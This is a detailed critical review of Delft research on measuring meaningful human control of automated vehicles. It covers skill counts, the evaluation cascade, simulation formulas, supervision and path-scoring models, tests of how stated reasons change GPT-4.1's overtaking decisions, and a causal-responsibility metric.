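Their conclusion is plausible, but most of the support for it comes from earlier research on skill loss. The table records the skills that the driver's role demands. The researchers describe a mismatch between those and the skills drivers have, but they did not measure the skills drivers have. That would mean testing how many of the 128 skills drivers still have after, say, a year with a level 3 car. The result would depend on how much they used the automation. Somebody who switches on a traffic-jam system twice a week and otherwise drives by hand gets plenty of practice. The mismatch is worst after long use of a system that works nearly everywhere, and when Heikoop and colleagues were writing, the supposed level 3 features in cars on sale worked only in very restricted conditions.

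The researchers acknowledge that their figures for levels 4 and 5 are speculative. If people stop owning cars, they may never check a tyre again, which would bring the skills down to zero. It is also unclear whether the Convention's rule against littering would still apply to the person inside or would apply to the car instead.

### What the counts can support

The size of each count depends on how finely the researchers divided their material. The Vienna Convention can be counted as 37 articles, 151 main rules or 254 detailed ones. A loss of 4 rules is therefore not comparable with a loss of 14 skills, because rules and skills are not equivalent units. Even within one row, checking the oil counts for as much as an emergency stop. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours matter more than others and suggest that later studies weight them by importance or frequency.

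The counts had changed little since an earlier conference version. *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018) reported the same 128 skills and 254 rules, and 64 knowledge-based behaviours instead of 65. The analysis of Level 3 was less settled. The 2018 paper described counting knowledge-based behaviour at that level as "guesswork" and assumed that the automation would take over the entire driving task. The 2019 version calls the same exercise "arbitrary" and adds the case of a system that works only in traffic jams. Both versions have the same lead researcher, and neither reports a check by a second, independent coder.

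The rows may also not measure Rasmussen's three types. A skill on a driving test is not necessarily skill-based behaviour, which runs without conscious attention. Checking the oil takes conscious attention, and the baseline rests entirely on newly qualified drivers, who need a great deal of it to merge onto a motorway. The knowledge-based row has a similar problem, because once a course has taught somebody how to handle a skid, the response starts to become a rule or a skill. To some extent, the rows therefore sort behaviours by the kind of document in which the researchers found them.

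Heikoop and colleagues list the lack of empirical testing among their limitations. They still firmly conclude that the present levels of automation, especially level 3, fail at tracking because the car requires more of drivers than they can intend or perform. The counts do not directly support this conclusion. Tracking concerns whether the car's behaviour would change with people's reasons, and the table does not record this. For example, a level 3 car might brake reliably for every cyclist while its driver gradually forgets how to merge.

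The counts are more useful for tracing, since a person who can no longer perform a task is a poor candidate for having control over it. Heikoop and colleagues suggest that designers or control-room operators may be better candidates at higher levels of automation. They may well be right, but the table covers only drivers, so it gives a reason to consider other people without showing that they would do better.

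In a focus group summarised by Santoni de Sio and colleagues, 11 Dutch driver examiners objected to how manufacturers had brought driver assistance to market, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that drivers understood it. They disagreed about the remedy, and some doubted that training could teach people to supervise automation. These examiners preferred that drivers learn by experience, which leaves open who is responsible for the car while they learn. The group wanted assistance to be intuitive, easy and even fun, and did not want monitoring to become one of the driver's key tasks. Eleven examiners from one country cannot establish how common the problem is. But they observe new drivers directly, and they described a failure of tracing that a count of abilities cannot capture, since it would remain even if every driver kept all 128 skills.

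### How the evaluation cascade works

The evaluation cascade includes this sense of responsibility alongside ability. Santoni de Sio and colleagues credit the cascade to a 2019 paper by Calvert and others, but their reference list points to Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*. That paper analyses three crashes and contains no evaluation cascade table. The cascade more likely comes from Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, which proposes a way of putting meaningful human control into practice and gives four example applications. The account below relies on Santoni de Sio and colleagues' description of the procedure and the one worked case they report, a car that either a person or the automation can drive.

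| Aspect | What the assessor rates | Score in the published case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exertion of operational control (steering, braking, accelerating) | 5 |
| B | Involvement of a human agent | 4 |
| C | That agent's ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
| D | That agent's ability to understand their moral responsibility for the system | 2 |

Aspects C and D come straight from the tracing condition. A and B are preliminary checks that somebody or something is operating the vehicle and that a person is involved. The assessor then proceeds as follows:

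1. Rate each relevant agent, such as the driver or a designer, on each aspect, using a six-point scale from 0 to 5.
2. For each aspect, keep only the highest rating that any agent received.
3. Work down from A to D. At each step, compare the rating for that aspect with the score carried forward from the step before, and carry forward the lower of the two. This is the critical score.
4. Take the critical score at D as the final score for tracing.

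In symbols, if r(i, k) is the rating of agent i on aspect k, then

final score = min over k of [ max over i of r(i, k) ].

The final score is a running minimum, so it equals the lowest score on any aspect, whatever order the aspects are in. The order does help a reader see where the score dropped. In the published case, the car's critical score starts at the maximum of 5, then falls to 4 at human involvement and to 2 at understanding, which is its final score. The second drop reflects people's limited grasp of how the system works in practice and of their own moral responsibility for it.

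The two low scores may not be equally informative. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the figures for A and B critical scores, and if the 2 for D is also a critical score, it might only be the 2 from C carried forward. The best actual rating for moral responsibility could then be anything from 2 to 5. A manufacturer would want to know the actual rating because it affects whether better instruction about the car would raise the final score. If people already understood their responsibility very well, such instruction could raise the score to 4, but if that understanding also deserved a 2, the score would stay at 2. Published cascades should therefore include the original ratings next to the critical scores.

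Minimums and maximums suit ordinal ratings because they use only the order of the categories. The weakest aspect also limits the result, whereas in the additive formula Calvert and Mecacci used for their simulations, a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. The stricter treatment seems right for tracing, because no amount of technical knowledge makes up for a complete lack of responsibility. However, many improvements don't change the score, such as raising human involvement from 4 to 5 in the published case.

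Aspect A fits the theory less well. Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify it by saying that there can be no control unless the vehicle is being operated. If only human operation counts, a driverless shuttle scores 0 on A and therefore 0 overall, however well its makers and supervisors understand it. That contradicts the Delft account's central idea that people can have meaningful control over a system nobody operates directly. If operation by software counts too, the conflict with the theory is smaller, but nearly every working vehicle scores highly and A has little effect. Their description is consistent with both readings. They say that the critical score comes from the human agents, but in discussing the published case they seem to credit the 5 to the automated control system.

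### When the engineer understands and the driver feels responsible

Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the highest rating for each aspect because one agent who performs an aspect perfectly may be enough to guarantee control. This makes sense for steering, since a car needs only one competent driver and a passenger who cannot drive doesn't make it less safe.

It makes less sense for understanding and responsibility. The tracing condition, in their own words, requires at least one agent with "both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness". The cascade takes the best score for each separately, so the two scores can come from different people. Suppose an assessor gave these invented ratings to a level 2 car:

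| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Higher rating | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C: understanding | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: moral responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5 on the cascade, twice the score of the published case, even though neither the driver nor the engineer satisfies tracing. The driver accepts responsibility for a machine she barely understands, while the engineer understands it perfectly but thinks accidents are the driver's responsibility. This is close to the textbook responsibility gap that the theory is supposed to detect.

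Reversing the two operations fixes this. The assessor first takes the lower of C and D for each person, and then takes the highest result across people. The driver and the engineer each get 1 out of 5, so the highest result is also 1.

The minimum within each person should cover only C and D. Suppose the manufacturer also employs a safety manager who never drives the car (0 on A), has some involvement in its use (3 on B), understands it well (4 on C) and fully expects to answer for what it does (4 on D). She satisfies tracing to a high degree. A minimum over all four aspects would give her 0 because she is not at the wheel, which again conflicts with the theory. A better formula is

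final score = min { max A, max B, max over i of [ min(Cᵢ, Dᵢ) ] },

where Cᵢ and Dᵢ are person i's ratings for understanding and responsibility. With only the driver and the engineer, the car scores 1. With the safety manager on the list, it scores 4.

The published rule can never give a lower score than the corrected one. It takes the best rating on each aspect separately, and no person's weaker rating can exceed the best rating anyone received on that aspect. High scores under the published rule are therefore less trustworthy than low ones, because they may be inflated. The conclusion of the published case still holds, because a car that scored 2 under the published rule scores at most 2 under the corrected one. It might score less if the best understanding and the best sense of responsibility belonged to different people.

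The Delft group had already described this problem in real cars. In *Gaps in the control*, Calvert and colleagues consider the drivers and designers involved in three crashes of partly automated vehicles. They doubt that the drivers properly understood what the cars could do or how well they themselves could react, but think drivers should be able to see that they might have to answer for a failure. The designers evidently knew the limits of their systems, since the manufacturers published warnings about them, but many companies used those warnings to shield themselves, which suggests that they did not fully see themselves as responsible. Calvert and colleagues conclude that tracing failed for both groups. They reached the right verdict by considering each group separately, but an assessor who entered the same judgements into the cascade would get a much better score.

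That analysis has little evidence about attitudes. A company's disclaimer is better evidence of its lawyers' concerns than of its engineers' attitudes. Anyone who rates aspect D also has to decide whether to measure what a driver should have understood or what the driver did understand. Rating people on what they should understand would raise the scores without improving anyone's control.

Each person involved in tracing needs both understanding and responsibility, even if a well-run organisation divides its labour between, say, a driver and an engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that designing for tracing involves "different human agents along the chain", but they ask that these agents be capable of their own tasks *and* aware of their responsibility. If the engineer explains the car's limits to the driver, the driver's rating for understanding goes up and the result under the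 corrected rule reflects this. If they never speak, it is hard to see how they share either understanding or responsibility.

Their wording suggests a stricter test than the corrected rule. The safety manager's score of 4 shows that one person both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it, but it does not help the driver, who still scores 1 for understanding and still has to take the wheel. For a system that depends on a human takeover, an assessor should also rate whoever has to take over on that task and report the result separately, so that a high score for someone else in the company does not hide a low score for the driver.

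Taking the maximum across people also creates an incentive to list more of them, because under either rule an added person can raise the score but never lower it. Under the published rule, a manufacturer could improve its result by listing an ethicist who takes moral responsibility very seriously but has never seen the software. The corrected rule at least requires the added person to understand the system as well. Assessors also need to define "the driver" as a role. If every owner of the model counted as a separate agent, the maximum would reflect only the best-informed owner. These points would matter at least as much if assessors applied the cascade to a munition, where the chain of designers, planners and commanders is longer.

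### Would two assessors agree?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect policymakers and engineers to be the typical users of the cascade. They call the published table a "compressed concept version" that users can expand, and describe the ratings as subjective. Subjective ratings are common in psychology, where people usually report their own attitudes. Here the assessor has the harder task of judging how well somebody else understands a machine.

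Regulators are one likely group of users, and Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, assessed current regulation against the tracking and tracing conditions, drawing on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government. On tracing, the experts said that driving tests still concentrate on handling a conventional vehicle and do not prepare people to supervise an automated one. On tracking, Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the vehicle now has behaviour of its own, which regulators never had to test before. The experts wanted certification to cover software updates that can change this behaviour after approval, and they also proposed continuous assessment of drivers. Calvert and Zgonnikov argue that authorities can no longer certify drivers and vehicles separately. These views are expert opinion rather than a clause-by-clause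 reading of the law, so they indicate where practitioners see gaps but not what any particular regulation requires.

Participants at the workshop also heard that regulators interpret the same vague policies differently, and they might well do the same with a scale from 0 to 5. No published study appears to have had independent assessors rate the same vehicle with the cascade, so its reliability is unknown. A dozen engineers and officials could test this inexpensively by rating 20 vehicles from the same documents without conferring. Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time, so a researcher would calculate it for every pair of raters on each aspect. A weighted version of kappa treats ratings of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 5. However, the researcher has to decide how far apart the categories are to choose the weights, because an ordinal scale only ranks them.

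Agreement between assessors matters most on the weakest aspect. Suppose a second assessor of the published case gave the same ratings as the first, except for a 3 on both understanding and responsibility. The final score would rise by a full point, from 2 to 3. If she gave a 3 only for responsibility, the final score would stay at 2 and the disagreement would not show. A study of reliability therefore has to compare the individual ratings as well as the final scores.

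The closest thing to an outside assessment is a focus group reported in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), in which five experts discussed how to measure meaningful human control. The discussion supported quantifying traceability, the paper's term for the tracing condition, and suggested that an operator's situational awareness and performance could provide objective measures of some aspects of it. The experts did not independently score a set of systems, so the focus group did not test whether their ratings would agree.

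Verhagen and colleagues offer a way to rely less on opinion. In their setup, a robot makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator, who can intervene at any time. Sometimes a decision the robot treats as routine will in fact be sensitive, for example because it affects whether firefighters go into a burning building to look for victims. The researchers propose counting a hit if the operator steps in and a miss if she does not. Stepping in when the decision really was routine counts as a false alarm.

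Counting hits and misses in a simulated fire would give an assessor firmer evidence than a general impression of whether the operator understands the robot. Two observers should agree more easily on whether she intervened than on whether her understanding deserves a 2 or a 3. But they would still have to agree on which decisions were morally sensitive, and her interventions would reveal little about whether she felt responsible for the decisions she let pass. Verhagen and colleagues therefore combine such measures with subjective ratings and interview the operators afterwards about the reasons for the outcomes.

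## Formulas tested in computer simulation

Everyone who enters the same values into a formula gets the same score, which is not yet guaranteed with the evaluation cascade. Choosing the formula still takes judgement. Calvert and Mecacci published what they call a "first quantifiable operationalisation" of meaningful human control in traffic, and tested it on a simulated car that has to overtake a cyclist. Later Delft studies also included a cyclist but changed almost everything else.

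### The equations

The score for control is the sum of the two conditions, and each condition has two parts:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = R_safe + R_dur

tracing = knowledge × capacity

R_safe represents the general wish not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, and R_dur the driver's wish for a short trip. Each should lie between 0 and 1. Safety depends on the sideways gap between car and cyclist (w_cyc), the gap between car and centre line (w_CL), and the car's speed v:

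safety = [ log(a₁ · w_cyc / v) + log(a₂ · w_CL / v) ] / b

The constants are a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 5. R_safe equals this value, with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because a few extra centimetres matter a great deal when the car is close but hardly at all when it has plenty of room.

The duration reason combines time and speed:

R_dur = c₁ · g(T) + (1 − c₁) · (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀

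Here g(T) decreases as T, the time needed to pass the cyclist, increases, and v₀ is the driver's desired speed of 12 metres per second. The weight on passing time is c₁ = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for speed. Driving at 9 metres per second instead of 12 therefore reduces the speed part from 0.2 to 0.15.

On the tracing side, knowledge grows with the number of encounters k:

knowledge = d₁ + (1 − 1/kʰ) · (1 − d₁)

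With d₁ = 0.4, knowledge starts at 0.4 and approaches 1. The parameter h controls how quickly this happens, but the paper gives no value for it, so anyone repeating the simulation has to guess one. By the tenth encounter, knowledge would be 0.94 if h were 1 and 0.81 if h were 0.5.

Capacity depends on the share s of encounters that went badly:

capacity = d₂ + min(1 − q · s, 1) · (1 − d₂)

The stated values are d₂ = 0.5 and q = 2. One bad experience in ten gives

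capacity = 0.5 + (1 − 2 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.9.

With these values the expression simplifies to 1 − s, so capacity equals the car's success rate. Calvert and Mecacci describe d₂ as a base level of capability, but it doesn't set a minimum, since a car that failed every time would have a capacity of 0.

The car overtakes as soon as

2 × knowledge × capacity × R_safe > R_dur.

According to Calvert and Mecacci, the 2 balances the terms and has no physical meaning. (An earlier line in the same paper states the rule without it.) While the car waits behind the cyclist, R_dur falls, which lowers the safety score required for overtaking. With h = 1, a car that is at its tenth encounter and has had one bad experience has a tracing score of 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. It needs a safety score of 0.47 to overtake when R_dur is 0.8, but only 0.24 once R_dur has dropped to 0.4. A car on its first encounter would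 still need 0.5 at that point. The car thus accepts less safety both as it waits longer and as it gains experience. Human drivers may well behave like this, but it is odd to build it into a model of *meaningful* control without an argument.

### 200 encounters with a cyclist

The simulated car operates at SAE level 4 and meets the cyclist 200 times. Each encounter lasts up to 60 seconds and is simulated in steps of a tenth of a second. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves along a sine wave with some random variation. To keep the geometry simple, Calvert and Mecacci treat the car and cyclist as points and subtract their widths from the lane width, which leaves 1.2 metres.

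Once the car starts to overtake, it never changes that decision. If the cyclist swerves into its path during the manoeuvre, the model records a bad experience, which lowers capacity and adds a centimetre to the car's future target gap. Otherwise the car chooses its gap and speed to maximise the tracking score.

The safety formula cannot have produced the published results with the published values. The gaps are at most about 1.2 metres and the speed is 12 metres per second, so each ratio of gap to speed is at most about 0.1. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so both logarithms are negative and R_safe is 0. The ratios would stay below 1 even if the car slowed down, because it has to go faster than the cyclist's 4 metres per second to pass. The left side of the decision rule is therefore always 0, and the car should follow the cyclist for the full 60 seconds every time.

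In the reported results, the car does overtake, and its safety score rises with experience, so the simulation must have used a different formula or different values. The units may have been mixed up. If gaps of 60 centimetres on each side were entered as 60, and the logarithms were natural, the safety score would be a plausible 0.64. This is only a guess, and checking the code would confirm it or rule it out.

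Taking the results as reported, bad experiences became rarer over the 200 encounters, the car decided to overtake sooner, and the total score for control went up. The car's speed hardly mattered, because the optimisation left it at the desired 12 metres per second. (In their discussion, Calvert and Mecacci write that travel time increased, and that this raised the score. Their formula would lower the score in that case, so this is presumably a slip.)

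Calvert and Mecacci attribute the higher total to improvements in safety, duration and the car's abilities. But knowledge rises with every encounter, whatever happens in it. If h were 1, a car that repeated the same harmless manoeuvre 200 times and learned nothing would still gain almost 0.6 points. The drop in bad experiences is better evidence because it was not guaranteed, though a car that keeps a wider gap after each near miss would be expected to have fewer of them. They also chose not to benchmark the car against another controller, because they thought no existing approach captured the same values.

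### High tracking can hide absent tracing

The theory requires both conditions, which a sum doesn't respect. Consider two cars with invented scores:

| | Safety | Duration | Tracing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Car B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Car A comes out ahead although its tracing score is 0. On the theory's own terms it isn't under meaningful human control at all.

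The problem arises partly because tracking adds two reasons and can approach 2, whereas tracing is a product of two numbers that never exceed 1. Calvert and Mecacci say they weight the conditions equally, but tracking has about twice the range. Adding more reasons to the model would widen this difference. Halving the tracking score would fix the range and put car B ahead in this example, but one condition could still compensate for the other. A car with perfect tracking and no tracing would then score 1 and still beat a car with 0.45 on both.

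Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because either is useless without the other. Somebody who cannot move or give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive. The same holds for tracking and tracing, so they should have multiplied these too, or put them on a common scale and taken the lower score. Reporting two separate scores would be better still, because a designer would have to fix a tracking failure quite differently from a tracing failure.

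A more serious problem is that the tracing score describes the car and not a person. In the simulation, "knowledge" counts the car's encounters and "capacity" is the car's success rate. Calvert and Mecacci refer to the knowledge and capacity of the "vehicle/driver", but at level 4 the vehicle makes the decision and the driver needn't learn anything from it. The equation omits moral awareness because they assume it is present. After 200 encounters, the car's owner may understand it no better than on the day of purchase, and perhaps less well, since its behaviour has changed. The success rate is useful for assessing the car's performance, but not for measuring human control.

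The tracking score measures whether the car's behaviour suits two reasons, not whether it would change if those reasons changed. The simulated driver is always equally hurried, so the simulation cannot distinguish a car that responds to the driver's haste from one that always drives at 12 metres per second. A researcher would have to run the same encounters with an unhurried driver to tell them apart.

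Calvert and Mecacci anticipate much of this criticism. They call their choices "arbitrary, but nevertheless logical" and say there is no evidence for or against adding the two conditions. The overtaking case is meant to demonstrate a mechanism, and they warn against reading much into its absolute values. They think control scores make most sense in comparisons, for instance of the same component at two points in time. They invite other researchers to propose better formulas.

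This defence works well for the parameter values, which somebody had to choose, but less well for the sum. The definition requires both conditions to hold, which rules out the sum without any need for evidence. The sum also fails as a way to compare cars A and B.

### A trigger for replanning

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a Delft dissertation, brings together two later models that deal with tracking alone. The earlier of the two is the supervision layer by Suryana and colleagues, which runs alongside a car's ordinary planning software and checks at each moment how satisfied the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist should be:

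| Person | Score of 1 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the line |
| Driver | The car is more than 12 m behind the cyclist, or has been closer for less than 10 s in total | e^(−0.2(t − 10)) after t seconds at close range |
| Cyclist: safety | The car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)) at a distance of d metres |
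| Cyclist: comfort | The car is more than 8 m away, or has been closer for less than 5 s in total | e^(−0.2(t − 5)) after t seconds at close range |

The cyclist's overall score is the product of safety and comfort. (The supervision paper and the dissertation's third chapter print the safety formula with the two distances swapped, so that a car 3 metres away would score 2.7 on a scale that ends at 1. The table follows the corrected version in the fourth chapter.)

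Any score below 0.7 triggers a new path. This rule avoids the compensation problem, because a high score for the policymaker cannot offset a low score for the cyclist.

Suryana and colleagues simulated the car with and without the supervision layer. Without it, the car crept behind the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. By then the driver's score had fallen to nearly 0. With supervision, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the oncoming lane, passed the cyclist, returned to its own lane and arrived after 18 seconds. All three scores dropped during the manoeuvre and then recovered to 1.

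The outcome depends heavily on how the researchers set up the planner. In normal driving, the planner treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle. After a trigger, it may relax this restriction, which allows the car to overtake. The simulation therefore shows that the trigger works and that a car allowed to break the lane rule arrives sooner than one that isn't.

The formulas also contain a value judgement. The constant 0.2 applies per metre for the policymaker and per second for the driver, so one metre into the oncoming lane lowers the policymaker's score as much as one extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. The driver's score falls below 0.7 less than two seconds after their patience runs out, but the policymaker's does so only when the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line. On a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a car driving along the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over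 and scores 0.705. It could continue indefinitely without triggering a new plan on the policymaker's account, while a slightly impatient driver triggers one almost at once. The researchers say that users can adjust the constants, which would be necessary in this case.

The driver's formula also has a loophole. It penalises following at close range, as a stand-in for lost time. A car that drops back to 13 metres and trails the cyclist for the rest of the journey therefore satisfies every row of the table and scores 1 for all three people, though this may not serve the driver's reason, which was to arrive quickly. A better formula would compare the car's progress with how far it could have got on a clear road in the same time.

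### Choosing among four paths

The trigger leaves open which new path the car should take. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, proposed a score for comparing the candidates:

S(T) = B(w) · Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(T)

Sᵢ(T) is person i's score averaged over path T, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. B is a balance function intended to discourage giving anyone too little weight.

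Their test case comes from a video in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid line while a human driver ahead overtook illegally. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The car has four options:

| Path | Who benefits most |
|---|---|
| Overtake with a small gap | Driver |
| Overtake with a medium gap | Driver and cyclist |
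| Overtake with a large gap, further into the oncoming lane | Cyclist |
| Stay behind | Policymaker |

When all three people had equal weight, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues say that they do not endorse breaking the traffic rules and that the model is meant to reveal such tensions. But the highest-scoring path also passes closest to the cyclist, which is a reason to be suspicious of the formula.

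The 8-metre threshold may explain it. The threshold makes sense for a car following a cyclist, but every car that overtakes on an ordinary road comes much closer. With the constants from the supervision layer, passing at 2 metres instead of 1 raises the cyclist's safety score from 0.25 to 0.30, while moving from 1 metre over the centre line to 2 lowers the policymaker's score from 0.82 to 0.67. An extra metre of clearance at the moment of passing therefore lowers the policymaker's score by nearly three times as much as it raises the cyclist's. A sensible first repair would be to use separate formulas for the distance behind a cyclist and the distance beside one.

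Adding up the three people's scores also brings compensation back, because high scores for some people can offset a low score for another. Suppose one path gives the policymaker and the driver 1 each and the cyclist 0.1, while another gives everybody 0.65. The averages are 0.7 and 0.65, so the first path has the higher sum despite the cyclist's low score. The second path would be better under the supervision layer's own rule, which uses the lowest score. It is strange to use the lowest score to decide when to change plans but an average to choose the new plan, since the new plan may fail the same test as the old one.

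The balance function ought to prevent this kind of neglect, but it cannot. Its formula is

B(w) = [ 1 − √((1/n) Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²) / √(Σ wᵢ*²) ] · min(wᵢ / wᵢ*),

where n is the number of people and wᵢ* is each person's ideal weight, here 1/3. B equals 1 for equal weights and 0 if anybody has no weight. It depends only on the weights and not on the path, so for any given weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number. The ranking stays as it was. If the cyclist's weight is tiny, all the totals shrink together, and the path that ignores the cyclist still wins. If the weight is exactly 0, all paths score 0 and the model has no preference.

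Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want strict compliance with the law may sometimes have to change the balance function as well as the weights. For fixed weights, no positive value of B can change the decision. B could affect it if it measured how evenly a path satisfied the three people instead of how even the weights are.

Their worked example also contains an error. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, they report B = 0.487, but the formula gives 0.404. They probably left out the denominator, which gives 0.487. The dissertation repeats the incorrect figure. The mistake doesn't affect the results because B doesn't affect them.

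The most useful result is that the preferred manoeuvre depended on the weights. It was the small gap when the driver had a high weight, the large gap when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. Near a boundary, a slight change in the weights switched the car from one manoeuvre to another. Suryana and colleagues conclude that somebody has to justify the weights, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't provide a way to do it. They also point out that a police officer may regard compliance as all or nothing, in which case a smooth curve for lane crossing misrepresents the reason it is meant to model.

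They hope regulators could use such scores when approving a vehicle, without access to the manufacturer's code. A regulator could also work backwards from a car's choice to the weights that would produce it. With only four paths, this would only narrow the weights to a range, but that could be enough to show that a manufacturer had given cyclists very little weight.

### Giving reasons to a language model

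*CARE-Drive* (2026) comes closer than either of Suryana's models to testing how a car's behaviour changes when the reasons change. It concerns vision-language models, which have no separate planning stage where an engineer could insert a formula. The Delft researchers therefore treated the model as a closed box. They gave it the cyclist scene, varied the text accompanying the picture, and counted how often it chose to overtake.

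The researchers used three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. They left out newer models because of cost and access, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. In the basic scene, the car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with a double solid line, and no other traffic is around. Most of the experts Suryana had interviewed favoured overtaking here, and the researchers used this as the reference answer.

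Without any stated reasons, all three models stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The researchers then added a text with 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. It put avoiding physical harm first and gave principles for weighing the others against each other. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step, or to explore both options as separate branches before deciding. The number of decisions to overtake, out of 30 runs each, was:

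| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The stated reasons clearly made a difference. The researchers controlled the text, so the text caused the change. In this respect they are too modest when they write that they do not claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions. But they cannot tell whether the text worked *as a set of reasons*. They always added all 13 kinds together, along with principles for resolving conflicts, and a model might just treat the text as permission to break a traffic rule. Adding the reasons one at a time, or adding a text of equal length that favours staying behind, would help to separate these explanations.

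The next test kept GPT-4.1 and the reasons but changed the traffic and the permitted length of the model's explanation. With the separate-branches instruction, it chose to overtake this often in 30 runs:

| Traffic | Explanation of any length | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 28 | 0 |
| Vehicle waiting behind | 12 | 1 |

With unlimited explanations, the model overtook slightly more often when a vehicle was oncoming than when the road was empty, even though an oncoming vehicle is a reason not to overtake. The difference of five runs could be chance. The researchers count the 28 as strong agreement with the experts, but the reference answer they used was for the scene without oncoming traffic. They then chose the separate-branches instruction for the main experiment, partly because of this result, and acknowledge that selecting an instruction by its agreement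 with the desired answer may influence how responsive the model appears.

The main experiment used the scene with an oncoming vehicle and varied five things:

- **Time to collision (TTC)** with the oncoming vehicle, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds.
- Whether a vehicle was waiting behind (B).
- Whether the passenger was in a hurry (U).
- **Following time (F)** behind the cyclist, from 12 to 24 seconds.
- Whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences (L).

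All combinations together make 120 conditions, with 30 runs each. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability p of overtaking:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015 TTC + 1.330 B − 0.872 U − 0.049 F − 4.184 L

TTC and F run from 0 for the shortest time to 1 for the longest, and the other factors are either 0 or 1. When all five are 0, the predicted probability of overtaking is 12.4%. Changing one factor at a time gives:

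| Change | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 s away instead of 1.7 s | 74.3% |
| Vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 s behind the cyclist instead of 12 s | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the safety margin, as it should. It also responded to a vehicle behind. In the earlier test without oncoming traffic, however, such a vehicle had made it overtake less often, 12 times instead of 23. The direction of this effect therefore seems to depend on the rest of the scene. The regression cannot show this because it estimates one average effect for each factor.

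The driver's and the cyclist's reasons were poorly captured. A passenger in a hurry made overtaking less likely, and a longer wait had no statistically significant effect. In Suryana's supervision layer, the time spent behind the cyclist makes the car overtake, so two attempts to capture the same reasons in the same situation produced quite different behaviour.

The length of the explanation had the largest effect. Even with the oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, the regression predicts that limiting the explanation to a few sentences reduces the probability of overtaking from 74% to about 4%. No driver, cyclist or policymaker has a reason to want the car to behave differently because its explanation is short. The image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow had a similar fault. A system that tracks reasons should ignore such irrelevant factors, and *CARE-Drive* is valuable because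 it can detect when a system responds to them.

The limit matters in practice because long explanations take time. In the scene with oncoming traffic, GPT-4.1 needed almost 20 seconds on average for an unlimited answer, by which time the traffic would have moved on, and between 5 and 6 seconds for a short one. The researchers therefore used short answers when they connected the model to a driving simulator. The car always overtook on the empty road and always stayed behind when a vehicle was coming. This is sensible, but with short answers the model hardly ever overtook in oncoming traffic, however large the safety margin. The responsiveness found in the main experiment occurs mostly with unlimited answers, which take too long for a moving car.

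### Who limits whose options

These later models leave tracing aside. One Delft metric that might contribute to it measures causal responsibility, meaning how far one road user's action determined what another could do. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced it for simulated agents that move on a grid. Its starting point is that people in traffic influence each other mainly by taking away options. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) states the formula for the effect of agent i on agent j, which is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

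FeAR = (n_expected − n_actual) / n_expected.

Here n_actual is the number of moves open to j given what i did, and n_expected is the number that would have been open if i had made the move people expect based on norms. Suppose a cyclist would have 10 possible moves if a car stayed in its lane, but only 4 when the car squeezes past. The car's score is then 0.6. A negative score means that the car left the cyclist more room than expected. Each person also gets a score for their own path, which is the share of their options that others left open. The cyclist's score would be 0.4 if the car is the only other road user.

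*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extended the metric from a grid to continuous movement. It also used the metric to assign responsibility after an event and to help a vehicle plan a path that restricts others less.

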